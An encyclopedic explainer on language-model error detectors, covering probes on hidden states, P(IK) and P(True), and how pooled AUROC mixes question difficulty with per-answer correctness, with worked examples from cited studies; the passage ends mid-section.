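# Do error detectors for language models predict which questions a model will get wrong, or which answers are wrong?

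## The two things an error detector can predict

An error detector for a language model is a program that estimates, without access to the correct answer, whether the model's output is wrong. Some detectors use only text. For example, a detector might ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. White-box detectors also use the numbers the model computes internally while answering. People who run language models want error detectors because false answers are written as fluently as true ones. When a detector flags an answer, a person or program can look something up, try another model or withhold the answer.

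A language model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. An error detector may therefore predict either how often the model gets that question wrong or whether a particular answer is wrong. These predictions often agree, but a detector can be good at one and useless at the other.

### How one question gets right and wrong answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 after "The capital of Australia is", about one run in ten will name Sydney. Longer answers require more draws, which gives more chances for error, and a wrong token drawn early in a calculation can make every later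 line wrong.

A setting called temperature makes the draws more or less random. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. In practice this is only approximately true. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that answers from commercial interfaces still vary at temperature zero.

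The model computes these probabilities by passing each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state, which depends on the token and all the text before it. A probe is a small classifier that turns hidden states into a score. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1, written σ(w·h + b). To train a probe, a researcher has the model answer many questions, marks the answers, and adjusts the weights w and the constant b, without changing the model, until the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

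A pre-generation probe uses the hidden states of the question, before the model generates any answer tokens. Other probes use the hidden states of the answer, but these also depend on the question, because the question comes before the answer. A probe on the answer can therefore score well using only information about the question.

### Correctness and accuracy

Let Y(q,i) be 1 if answer i to question q is right and 0 if it is wrong. A per-sample error occurs when Y(q,i) = 0. The model's accuracy on a question, r(q) = E[Y(q,i)], is the average of Y(q,i) over all the answers the model might sample to that question at fixed settings. The question-level error rate is 1 − r(q).

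Researchers can't observe r(q) directly, so they estimate it by resampling, which means drawing several answers to the same question and counting the correct ones. The estimate is rough when they draw few answers. For a question that the model gets right half the time, ten answers give a standard error of 16 percentage points.

A single greedy answer is an even worse guide. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, explain that a model's most probable answer may be correct even when most of the probability is spread over many different wrong answers. Greedy decoding then always produces the correct answer, while sampling mostly produces wrong ones. The opposite happens when the most probable answer is wrong but most of the probability lies on correct answers in various wordings. Miftakhova and Zaytsev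 therefore train their pre-generation probes on the fraction of wrong answers among ten samples.

How much of the uncertainty about an answer belongs to the question, and how much to the draw? For a fixed question Y has variance r(q)(1 − r(q)), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong and largest at 50%. Across a whole set of questions, the law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = Var(r(q)) + E[r(q)(1 − r(q))].

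Var(r(q)) is the variance between questions, which is large when the model usually answers some questions correctly and others incorrectly. E[r(q)(1 − r(q))] is the average variance among answers to the same question.

If a model answers one question correctly 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, half of all its answers are right, and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each question's accuracy is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance between questions is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within each question is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the two parts add up to the total. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, a study of confidence scores in reasoning models, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same pair of accuracies to separate the two prediction targets.

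A detector that can only tell these two questions apart may label every answer to the easy one right and every answer to the hard one wrong. It will be correct nine times in ten but miss every error on the easy question. No pre-generation probe can reduce the 0.09, because it reads the hidden states before the sampling that determines whether an answer is right.

If the accuracies were 100% and 0%, the variance within questions would be zero and the two targets would coincide. Greedy decoding makes the accuracy on every question either 100% or 0%, so studies that use only greedy answers cannot separate the targets.

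Both parts are substantial in real models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the split to test scores and worked out a hypothetical case in which accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case, two thirds of the variance lies within questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, fitted a curve to actual accuracies on test questions, and the curve implies that half of the variance lies within questions. That share is probably too high for any single model, because Wang pooled the answers of models with similar overall scores. When those models fail on different questions, pooling moves the accuracies on those questions away from 0 and 1, which increases the variance within questions.

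Two studies of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) give lower figures. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents simulated monthly returns and had them decide whether their own forecasting model would beat the historical average. Liu ran each agent three times on 40 of the data sets. Variation between runs on the same data made up 26% of the variance of a single decision for Claude Opus 5.5, 41% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 46% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The variance is measured among data sets with the same correct decision, so these shares apply to correctness as well.

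*Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, reran agents built on DeepSeek and Gemini models on 80 problems with fresh random noise. On the rerun, agents solved 70% of the problems they had solved the first time and 6% of those they had failed. These figures would be 100% and 0% if the agent and problem fully determined the outcome, and equal if the outcome were all luck. The 64-point gap estimates the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between agent-problem pairs, which leaves roughly a third to luck.

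### P(IK) and P(True)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a predictor for each target and tested both on the same family of models. They called the question predictor P(IK), for "probability that I know", and the answer predictor P(True). Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was small and weak by the standards of 2026, but both designs are still in use.

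P(IK) is a prediction from the question alone. For each trivia question, the team sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data held 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", which trains the model to predict two thirds. The team added an extra output to the model, read it at the last token of the question, and trained the whole model with it. This is more than a probe, since the training changed the model, but it uses the same information as a pre-generation probe.

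On new trivia questions P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 at separating questions the model answered correctly more than half the time from the rest. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) On other kinds of task the results were uneven:

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
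| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (never in training) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is in general. They compared two models of equal size with different training data, A and B, on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. So P(IK) did partly depend on the particular model, but the difference was small, at about six percentage points.

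P(True) is a score for one proposed answer, and it needs no extra training. The model first samples an answer. It then gets a new prompt containing the question, that answer and two options, (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". In a second version, the prompt also lists five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas". If the question is who the third US president was, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, with Monroe as the answer to judge.

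Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and was mostly near 0.5. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated. Answers that scored above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. The list of five helped more on questions with short answers than on programs and worked maths solutions.

These results don't show how well P(True) identifies wrong answers to a given question. The tests mixed answers to many questions, so a judge that only recognised easy questions would also have done well. The list of five answers makes it even harder to separate this ability from spotting wrong answers, because it roughly shows the model how its own answers are distributed.

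Kadavath and colleagues also tested that distribution by drawing 200 answers per question and computing their entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. On trivia, a wide spread tended to go with wrong answers. On a set of programming problems, entropy predicted errors less well for larger models, because they often wrote many different programs that were all correct.

### Ignorance, difficulty and bad luck

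The 52-billion-parameter model gave the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" a P(IK) of 18%. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt, P(IK) rose to 78%. This is an example of ignorance, meaning a high error rate that comes from a missing fact and falls when someone supplies it.

"What is 622 * 363 − 596?", from the arithmetic set in the same study, is difficult in another way. The model doesn't need to look anything up, but it may make a mistake in the working even if it knows how to multiply. Taking more steps, or taking them more carefully, helps.

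The model that names Sydney one time in ten has neither problem. Its error rate on the question is low, so a user who got "Sydney" would probably get the right answer by asking again.

Ignorance and difficulty both lower r(q), so an error rate alone cannot distinguish them. Bad luck is part of the variation between answers to the same question, which a question-level prediction cannot explain.

It is hard to establish that a model doesn't know something. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) gave trivia questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and took one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each question from each model. They counted the knowledge as missing if all six answers were wrong and as present if all six were right. When they then changed the wording around the questions that a model had got right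 every time, 4% to 24% of the answers became wrong. Even an instruction to be factual and precise could cause errors. Under one such prompt, a Llama model changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

Adding a request for accuracy then fixed between 9% and 51% of these errors, depending on the model and the setting, but at most 3.2% of the errors on questions where the model had seemed to lack the knowledge. The sorting therefore picks up a difference that affects how errors can be fixed.

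A model that fails a question six times out of six may still have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of them when asked ordinary questions without being allowed to reason first. For example, a model might correctly state where the band Oasis played its first gig but be unable to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

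Models are more likely to have learned facts from Wikipedia than from almost any other source, so the share of facts they store is surely lower for obscure or private material. But when a strong model repeatedly fails to recall a well-documented fact, that is poor evidence that it never learned the fact. These failures behave more like difficulty than missing knowledge, since extra computation often helps the model recall a fact it had already stored.

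Researchers hold three views of what error detectors track, or should track. Some think detectors mostly use the question to estimate how often the model will get it wrong, which a probe can do before the answer begins, as in the question-only probes of *No Answer Needed* (2025). Others think the hidden states of an answer also carry information about whether that particular answer is wrong, beyond what can be predicted from the question. A third view is that both targets are too narrow, and a detector should estimate the whole distribution of answers the model might give.

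## How the usual accuracy score mixes the two targets

Researchers usually sum up a detector's performance in one AUROC, computed over answers to many questions. This pooled AUROC can be high even when the detector can't tell right answers from wrong answers to the same question, because nearly all the comparisons used to compute it are between answers to different questions.

### Counting pairs of answers

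Suppose a detector gives each answer a score S, with higher scores for answers that are more likely to be right. Pick one right answer a and one wrong answer b at random. Then

AUROC = P(S_a > S_b) + ½ P(S_a = S_b).

The AUROC is the average number of points a detector gets over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. It gets one point if it scores the right answer higher and half a point for a tie. When the two answers are to different questions, a detector can often rank them correctly based only on which question is easier.

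Take the earlier pair of questions, with ten answers to each: nine right for the easy question and one right for the hard one. A detector gives every answer to the easy question a score of 1 and every answer to the hard question a score of 0. The ten right and ten wrong answers form 100 pairs:

| Right answer is to | Wrong answer is to | Pairs | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy question | easy question | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
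| hard question | hard question | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| easy question | hard question | 81 | ranked correctly | 81 |
| hard question | easy question | 1 | ranked wrongly | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, as Zhou and colleagues calculate, although the detector is no help in choosing among the answers to either question.

Let λ be the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. Averaging over these pairs gives the within-question AUROC, and averaging over the rest gives the between-question AUROC, so

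pooled = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between.

In the example, λ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) uses this formula to explain why high scores for probes on reasoning models may reflect only problem difficulty.

A score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every answer to a given question gets the same score and every same-question pair is a tie. This is true of all pre-generation probes and of a score computed once from a whole batch of answers, such as their entropy. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested one such score, EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled programs are spread. EigenScore gives one number per programming problem,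 so it cannot rank the programs written for that problem.

If a study takes only one answer per question, it has no same-question pairs. Then λ is 0, the pooled AUROC equals the between-question AUROC, and the within-question AUROC can't be computed. A high score doesn't show whether the detector picks up only question difficulty or catches individual errors, because either kind of detector could do well on between-question pairs.

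### How high difficulty alone can score

The best possible question-only score is the model's accuracy on the question, r(q). Suppose accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's hypothetical case, and the study takes one answer per question. Questions with high accuracy supply more of the right answers, so the accuracy behind a randomly chosen right answer has density 2r. For a wrong answer the density is 2(1 − r), and the chance that the accuracy behind it is below r is 2r − r². The right answer therefore comes from the question with the higher accuracy with probability

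∫₀¹ 2r(2r − r²) dr = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

The score explains none of the variance within questions, which is two thirds of the total in this case, and still reaches 0.83.

Ranking answers by question difficulty alone gives an even higher AUROC when more of the accuracies lie near 0 and 1. With the U-shaped density 1/(π√(r(1 − r))), half of the variance lies within questions, and the same calculation gives 1/2 + 4/π², or about 0.91. The published probe results that Bulut examines have AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95, so a detector with no information about the particular answer could reach many of these scores.

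The calculation can also show that a detector measures more than question difficulty. No question-only score can have a higher pooled AUROC than r(q), so a detector that reliably exceeds it on the same answers must have some information about the answers themselves. But researchers need many answers per question to measure r(q) accurately, and with that many answers they can compute the within-question AUROC directly.

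### Why λ is small

Drawing more answers per question does little to change the pooled AUROC. If a study draws n answers to each of Q questions, a question with measured accuracy r̂ supplies nr̂ × n(1 − r̂) same-question pairs. Adding these up and dividing by the total number of pairs gives

λ = (1/Q) × mean[r̂(1 − r̂)] / (r̄(1 − r̄)),

where r̄ is the average accuracy over all the questions. The fraction on the right is the share of the variance in correctness that lies within questions. In the two-question example it is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, and dividing by two gives 0.18. With 200 questions and half of the variance within questions, λ is only 0.0025. The number of answers n cancels out.

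Zhou and colleagues had 512 answers per question from each of five models on three tests, two with 30 questions and one with 198. On average, 99.05% of the right–wrong pairs combined answers to different questions. At that share, raising the within-question AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1, with everything else unchanged, would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.005. One of their confidence scores had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 and a between-question AUROC of 0.801, but a within-question AUROC of only 0.583.

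Combining several test sets causes the same problem between sets. If one set is easier than another, a detector can raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher scores to everything in the easier set. For this reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), a study of models that also take in images and sound, does not use pooled AUROC as its main result. Reporting each set separately removes the effect of differences between sets, but not the effect of differences between questions within a set.

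### Measuring the two targets separately

Statisticians separated these measures for other kinds of grouped data before researchers applied the idea to language models. *Assessing the predictive ability of a multilevel binary regression model* (Van Oirbeek and Lesaffre, 2012) defined three versions of the concordance index for data with two levels. For yes-or-no outcomes, this index is the same as AUROC. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) applied the same separation to data on patients with brain injuries. Doctors usually choose treatments for patients within one hospital, so a model that predicts deaths should be able to rank patients in the same hospital. Knowing which hospitals have higher death rates doesn't help with that choice.

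Researchers must choose how much weight to give each group when they average within-group scores into one figure. In van Klaveren and colleagues' data on 2,081 patients in 35 European centres, the average within-centre score was 0.75 when all centres counted equally and 0.84 when centres with more precise estimates counted more. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) groups the data by user and ad position and weights each group by how often ads were shown or clicked.

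The way questions are weighted matters for language models too. The formula for the pooled AUROC holds only if each question counts in proportion to its number of right–wrong pairs. With ten answers, a question with five right and five wrong has 25 pairs, while one with nine right and one wrong has 9, so questions with rare errors count less. When Zhou and colleagues counted all questions equally, the confidence score's result on same-question pairs rose from 0.583 to 0.615.

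They measure the question-level target with a cross-question C-index. Among pairs of questions with different measured accuracies, this is how often the question with the higher accuracy also has the higher average score. A perfect difficulty score has a C-index of 1, but its between-question AUROC is usually lower because some wrong answers are to easy questions and some right answers are to hard ones. With evenly spread accuracies and one answer per question, that AUROC is 5/6, as calculated above.

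The within-question AUROC needs at least one right and one wrong answer per question, so researchers drop questions that the model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. This left Zhou and colleagues with 865 of 1,290 model-question pairs. Their C-index initially included the dropped questions, which are the easiest to rank because almost any difficulty score can separate questions the model always gets right from those it always gets wrong. When they computed the C-index on only the 865 remaining pairs, it fell from 0.740 to 0.666. The difference between it and the within-question AUROC of 0.615 shrank from 0.125 to 0.051, and the 95% interval for the smaller difference included zero. Part of the apparent advantage in ranking questions therefore came from computing the two scores on different sets of questions.

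The number of answers sampled per question also affects which questions count as mixed. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, ten samples will all be right about 90% of the time, and the question won't count as mixed. With 512 samples, this happens less than 1% of the time. A study with few samples therefore leaves out many of the rare errors on easy questions, which a question-level score cannot detect.

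Campos and colleagues treat the gap between pooled and within-question AUROC as the part of the pooled score that comes from ranking problems. This is a reasonable approximation, but only the pooled figure includes the uniform problems. Programs written for a problem the model always fails may contain more obvious mistakes. A detector that uses only the program would then have a higher pooled AUROC without estimating the problem's difficulty.

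### Comparing a detector with a question-only baseline

When a study has one answer per question, researchers can still check whether a detector does better than a predictor that sees only the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) illustrates the need for this check. Suppose a test combines easy questions about the period covered by a model's training data with questions about later events. The model will get nearly all its right answers on the earlier period, so a probe can do well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The study adds obscure questions about the earlier period, which the model often gets wrong. It also trains a baseline on features of the question such as its year, subject, length and keywords, and counts only the probe's lead over this baseline as evidence of information inside the model.

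Even very simple features can predict errors. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length predicted better than chance whether a model would solve a programming task. The study therefore used a straight-line fit to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, subtracted those predictions, and trained the probe on what remained.

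If a pre-generation probe beats such a baseline, the hidden states contain information that the baseline lacks about the model's chances of answering the question correctly. If a probe that reads the answer beats the baseline, it may have detected an error in the answer, or it may just estimate difficulty better than the baseline does. The baseline therefore has to be strong. Bulut used a human difficulty rating, the topic, five counts from the problem's text and the identity of the model. Bulut also notes that a pre-generation probe would be an even stronger baseline.

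Failing to beat the baseline can also be inconclusive. Bulut found no detectable gain from signals early in the answer, but the 95% interval for the gain was −0.054 to +0.167, so a useful gain is still possible.

The strongest baseline is the model's measured accuracy on the question, but this can reveal whether the answer being scored is right. With one answer per question, the measured accuracy is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it matches correctness perfectly. Researchers can avoid this by scoring each answer by the accuracy of the model's other answers to the same question, known as the leave-one-out pass rate.

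This makes the within-question AUROC 0 by construction. If s of a question's k answers are right, each right answer scores (s − 1)/(k − 1), because it isn't counted in its own score, and each wrong answer scores s/(k − 1), which is always higher. On the easy question with ten answers, each right answer scores 8/9 and the wrong one scores 1. In the two-question example, all 18 same-question pairs are now ranked in the wrong order, and the pooled AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81.

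On a test with hundreds of questions, λ is so small that this hardly affects the pooled figure, and the leave-one-out rate remains a good difficulty baseline. But its within-question score of 0 is an artefact, so a probe should need to score above 0.5 within questions, not just above 0, to count as having information about particular answers.

### Holding the question fixed

With several answers per question, researchers can test whether a detector ranks right answers above wrong ones when difficulty is the same for both. This takes many samples, because only questions with both right and wrong answers are usable. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, sampled four answers per question, and one within-question test had 73 usable pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, the score of a detector that guessed at random would have a standard error of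 about 6 percentage points, so only a score above roughly 0.61 would be clearly better than chance. Bulut did not have to generate answers, and instead used public data with 256 answers to each of 128 maths problems.

Another option is to compare answers to different questions of equal difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) groups questions with the same estimated difficulty and computes AUROC only within each group. This needs fewer answers per question but relies on accurate difficulty estimates. If a model's true accuracy differs between two questions in a group, a detector can still raise its AUROC by telling the questions apart.

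A probe may also fail a within-question test because of how researchers trained it. When the training data mix many questions, differences between questions are usually the easiest way to separate right from wrong answers, so the probe may never learn a weaker signal in the answers themselves. Bulut dealt with this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state from the individual hidden states for that problem and training a new probe on the differences. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of models that generate text by diffusion, centres hidden states in the same way.

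Centring removes whatever is constant across the answers to a question, so the probe can learn only from how the answers differ. With a linear probe, centring matters only during training, because at test time it shifts all the scores for a question by the same amount and so doesn't change their order.

Kirin's ranking probe does the same with pairs. It scores answers A and B to one question by w·(h_A − h_B), where h_A and h_B are their hidden states, so anything the hidden states share cancels out. Success on either test shows that the hidden states contain information about the particular answer. But this success doesn't give a threshold for judging a single answer, because the probe has learned only which of several answers to the same question is better.

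### Splitting the data and calculating uncertainty

Researchers train a probe on some answers and test it on others. If answers to the same question appear in both groups, the probe can memorise whether the model usually gets that question right. Kirin reports that a similar leak, between examples built from the same source item, inflated results in earlier versions of the work. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* avoids the problem by using one answer per task. A pre-generation probe loses nothing by this, because it can't distinguish between answers to the same task. For a probe that reads the answer, it is better to keep several answers per question and put them all in either the training set or the test set, as Campos and colleagues do with ten programs per problem.

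Scores can still be inflated when the data is split by question. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* computes AUROC on the test set for several layers and reports the highest. Even if no layer contained any information, the highest of several noisy scores would tend to be above 0.5.

Confidence intervals must also account for which answers share a question, because those answers are not independent. Suppose a study has 100 answers to each of 100 questions, and half of the variance lies between questions. Its estimate of average accuracy is only about as precise as one from 200 independent answers, not 10,000. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which correct for this and are larger when results within a group agree more closely.

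To estimate the uncertainty in an AUROC, researchers usually resample whole questions. Campos and colleagues draw problems at random with replacement 2,000 times, keep all the programs for each problem together, and compare every detector on the same draws. Using the same approach, Bulut found a 95% interval of 0.735 to 0.919 for a pooled AUROC based on 1,024 answers. The interval is wide because the answers covered only 128 problems.

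## The view that detectors mostly read the question

A detector can predict many of a model's errors before the model starts to answer. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on the hidden states of the question alone and another of the same kind on those of the question and answer together. They tested three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the AUROC was 0.810 from the question alone and 0.854 with the answer included. Guessing scores 0.5, so the detector had almost nine tenths of its advantage over guessing with the question alone.

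The question-only version also beat semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, so it requires several complete answers to each question. The comparison favours the detector because it was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while semantic entropy involves no training.

Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, had earlier found a similar pattern in accuracy. On questions that people had typed into Google, their classifier's accuracy in predicting whether Llama 2 7B would err was 71.8% from the question alone and 72.8% from the question and answer. On school maths problems, the figures were 66.0% and 65.8%. The gap was larger for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Google questions, at almost nine percentage points.

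Results like these are the main evidence for the view that detectors mostly estimate how often the model gets a question wrong. If a probe scores nearly as well without seeing the answer, a detector that does see it may also get most of its score from the question.

### How to build a pre-generation probe

Kadavath and colleagues retrained a whole model to get P(IK). *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) showed that a simple probe on an unchanged model could make a similar prediction, even without a question. Gottesman and Geva gave models the text "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon, and took the hidden states at the last token of the name. Their probe, KEEN, used these to predict what share of questions about Napoleon the model would answer correctly.

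They collected 3,472 names and tested the probe on a fifth of them. For six models, the correlation between the predicted and actual shares was between 0.58 and 0.68. The number of visits to each name's Wikipedia page, a rough measure of fame, had a correlation of at most 0.32 with the actual shares. Each name had only about five questions, so the actual shares are imprecise, and even a perfect probe would have had a correlation below 1.

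Most later probes start from a question. The one in *No Answer Needed* is about as simple as a probe can be:

1. Run the model on a question and save its hidden state at the question's last token. This is the first hidden state that can depend on the whole question.
2. Let the model answer, and mark the answer right or wrong. The researchers used temperature 0, so each question had one answer and one label.
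3. Average the hidden states for the questions the model got right, and do the same for those it got wrong. Call these averages μ₁ and μ₀. The probe's weights are the difference, w = μ₁ − μ₀.
4. Score a new question by how far its hidden state h lies in that direction from the midpoint m = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2. The score is (h − m)·w / ‖w‖.
5. Repeat this for different layers and keep the best one. The researchers set aside 10,000 trivia questions for this choice. They divided the remaining questions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, until each part had served as the test.

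The best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the model. Training the probe on 160 questions gave stable results, and training it on 2,560 worked as well as using the full training set of about 48,000.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried a probe at every layer and at each of the few fixed tokens that chat software adds after the user's question to mark where the reply begins. They picked the best position and layer on a validation set and used the test set only once. Bhatnagar and colleagues report the best layer for each combination, which would inflate their scores somewhat if they chose that layer using the test questions.

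A probe can also use every token of the prompt. Miftakhova and Zaytsev give token j a weight proportional to exp(q·h_j), where the probe learns the vector q during training, and then classify the weighted average. For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, this probe had an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.586 for a linear probe on a plain average. So when a pre-generation probe scores badly, a better probe may still find the information.

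### From trivia to other subjects

*No Answer Needed* trains a probe on trivia questions and tests it on other questions, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It compares the probe with a classifier that uses only an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. The paper also prompts each model to give its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

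| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School maths problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

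On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. It lost this lead on other subjects, probably because it had learned which kinds of trivia questions are hard. The probe transferred well to cities, birth years and simple sums, and less well to medals.

The trivia probe was close to chance on school maths problems, which take several steps. Probes trained on those problems did reasonably well, so the hidden states contain useful information that the trivia probe doesn't use. When the researchers trained a separate probe on each of the smaller sets, the probes' weights mostly pointed in unrelated directions. A probe trained on one narrow subject may therefore learn cues that work only for that subject.

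The probe missed some errors that no question-only detector could be expected to catch. One of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Milne is famous and the model does well on famous people, so a high score for that question is reasonable even though the answer is wrong.

### Maths, code and longer reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on maths and coding problems. For greedy answers from two Qwen models specialised in maths, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.84 and 0.79 over three maths sets, while a classifier based on the words in each problem scored 0.64 and 0.68. But for a small general-purpose Qwen model, the length of the problem alone predicted success better (0.73) than the linear probe did (0.68).

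The predictions got worse when a model reasoned longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has three settings for reasoning effort. At each setting, the researchers sampled five answers per problem and tried to predict whether the most common answer would be right.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words in problem | Length of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
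| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

A small neural network recovered much of the loss at high effort, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the hidden states still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't use. This can explain only part of the loss, because the two baselines in the last columns don't use hidden states and also declined. The problems that the model still fails at high effort are probably harder to recognise from the question.

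The recovery also did not appear in a second test, on problems from a school maths competition. There the probes predicted the share of sampled answers that would be right. From low to high effort, the rank correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear probe and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the non-linear one. These figures are noisy, because the model fails few problems at high effort and the researchers sampled only five answers to each. But current models usually reason at length before they answer, so the low-effort scores likely overstate how well the probes would work on them.

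For code, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe predicting whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model would solve a task at its first attempt. The model solved 40% of the 444 tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. The study repeated the procedure on 50 random splits, each time choosing the layer using only the training data. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, and the probe still scored 0.842 after the study removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states.

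Length is a weak baseline, though. On LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues' word-based classifier scored 0.86 and 0.84 for two Qwen coding models, not far below the probes' 0.91 and 0.90. For a DeepSeek model, it scored slightly higher than the probe. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.881, because they count a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. Still, much of the 0.881 could come from what is visible in the text of the task.

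The view that detectors mostly read the question could be true whether their signal comes from the question's wording or from something only the model's hidden states contain. The source of the signal does matter for claims that a model knows its own limits, and *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that cues in the question have inflated many such claims.

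### Training on the error rate

What should the label be when there is no answer yet? Miftakhova and Zaytsev argue that a pre-generation probe should learn the question-level error rate, p = 1 − r(q), because at that point no particular answer exists to be right or wrong. They sample N answers and let Z_j be 1 if answer j is wrong and 0 if it is right. The label is the share of wrong answers,

ŷ = (Z₁ + … + Z_N)/N.

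If T is the number of wrong answers, the estimate T/N has expected value p and variance p(1 − p)/N. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that no other unbiased estimate based on the same marks has a lower variance. This follows from the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem, because T contains all the information in the marks about p, and T/N is the only function of T whose expected value is p for every possible p.

A greedy label can be far from p, because it depends only on the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers a probability of 0.1. The greedy answer is right, so its label is 0, but p is 0.7.

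A label from one randomly sampled answer has no such bias. It is wrong with probability p, so it is correct on average, only very noisy. Using ten samples cuts the variance to a tenth. The training loss for a prediction p̂ is

−ŷ log p̂ − (1 − ŷ) log(1 − p̂).

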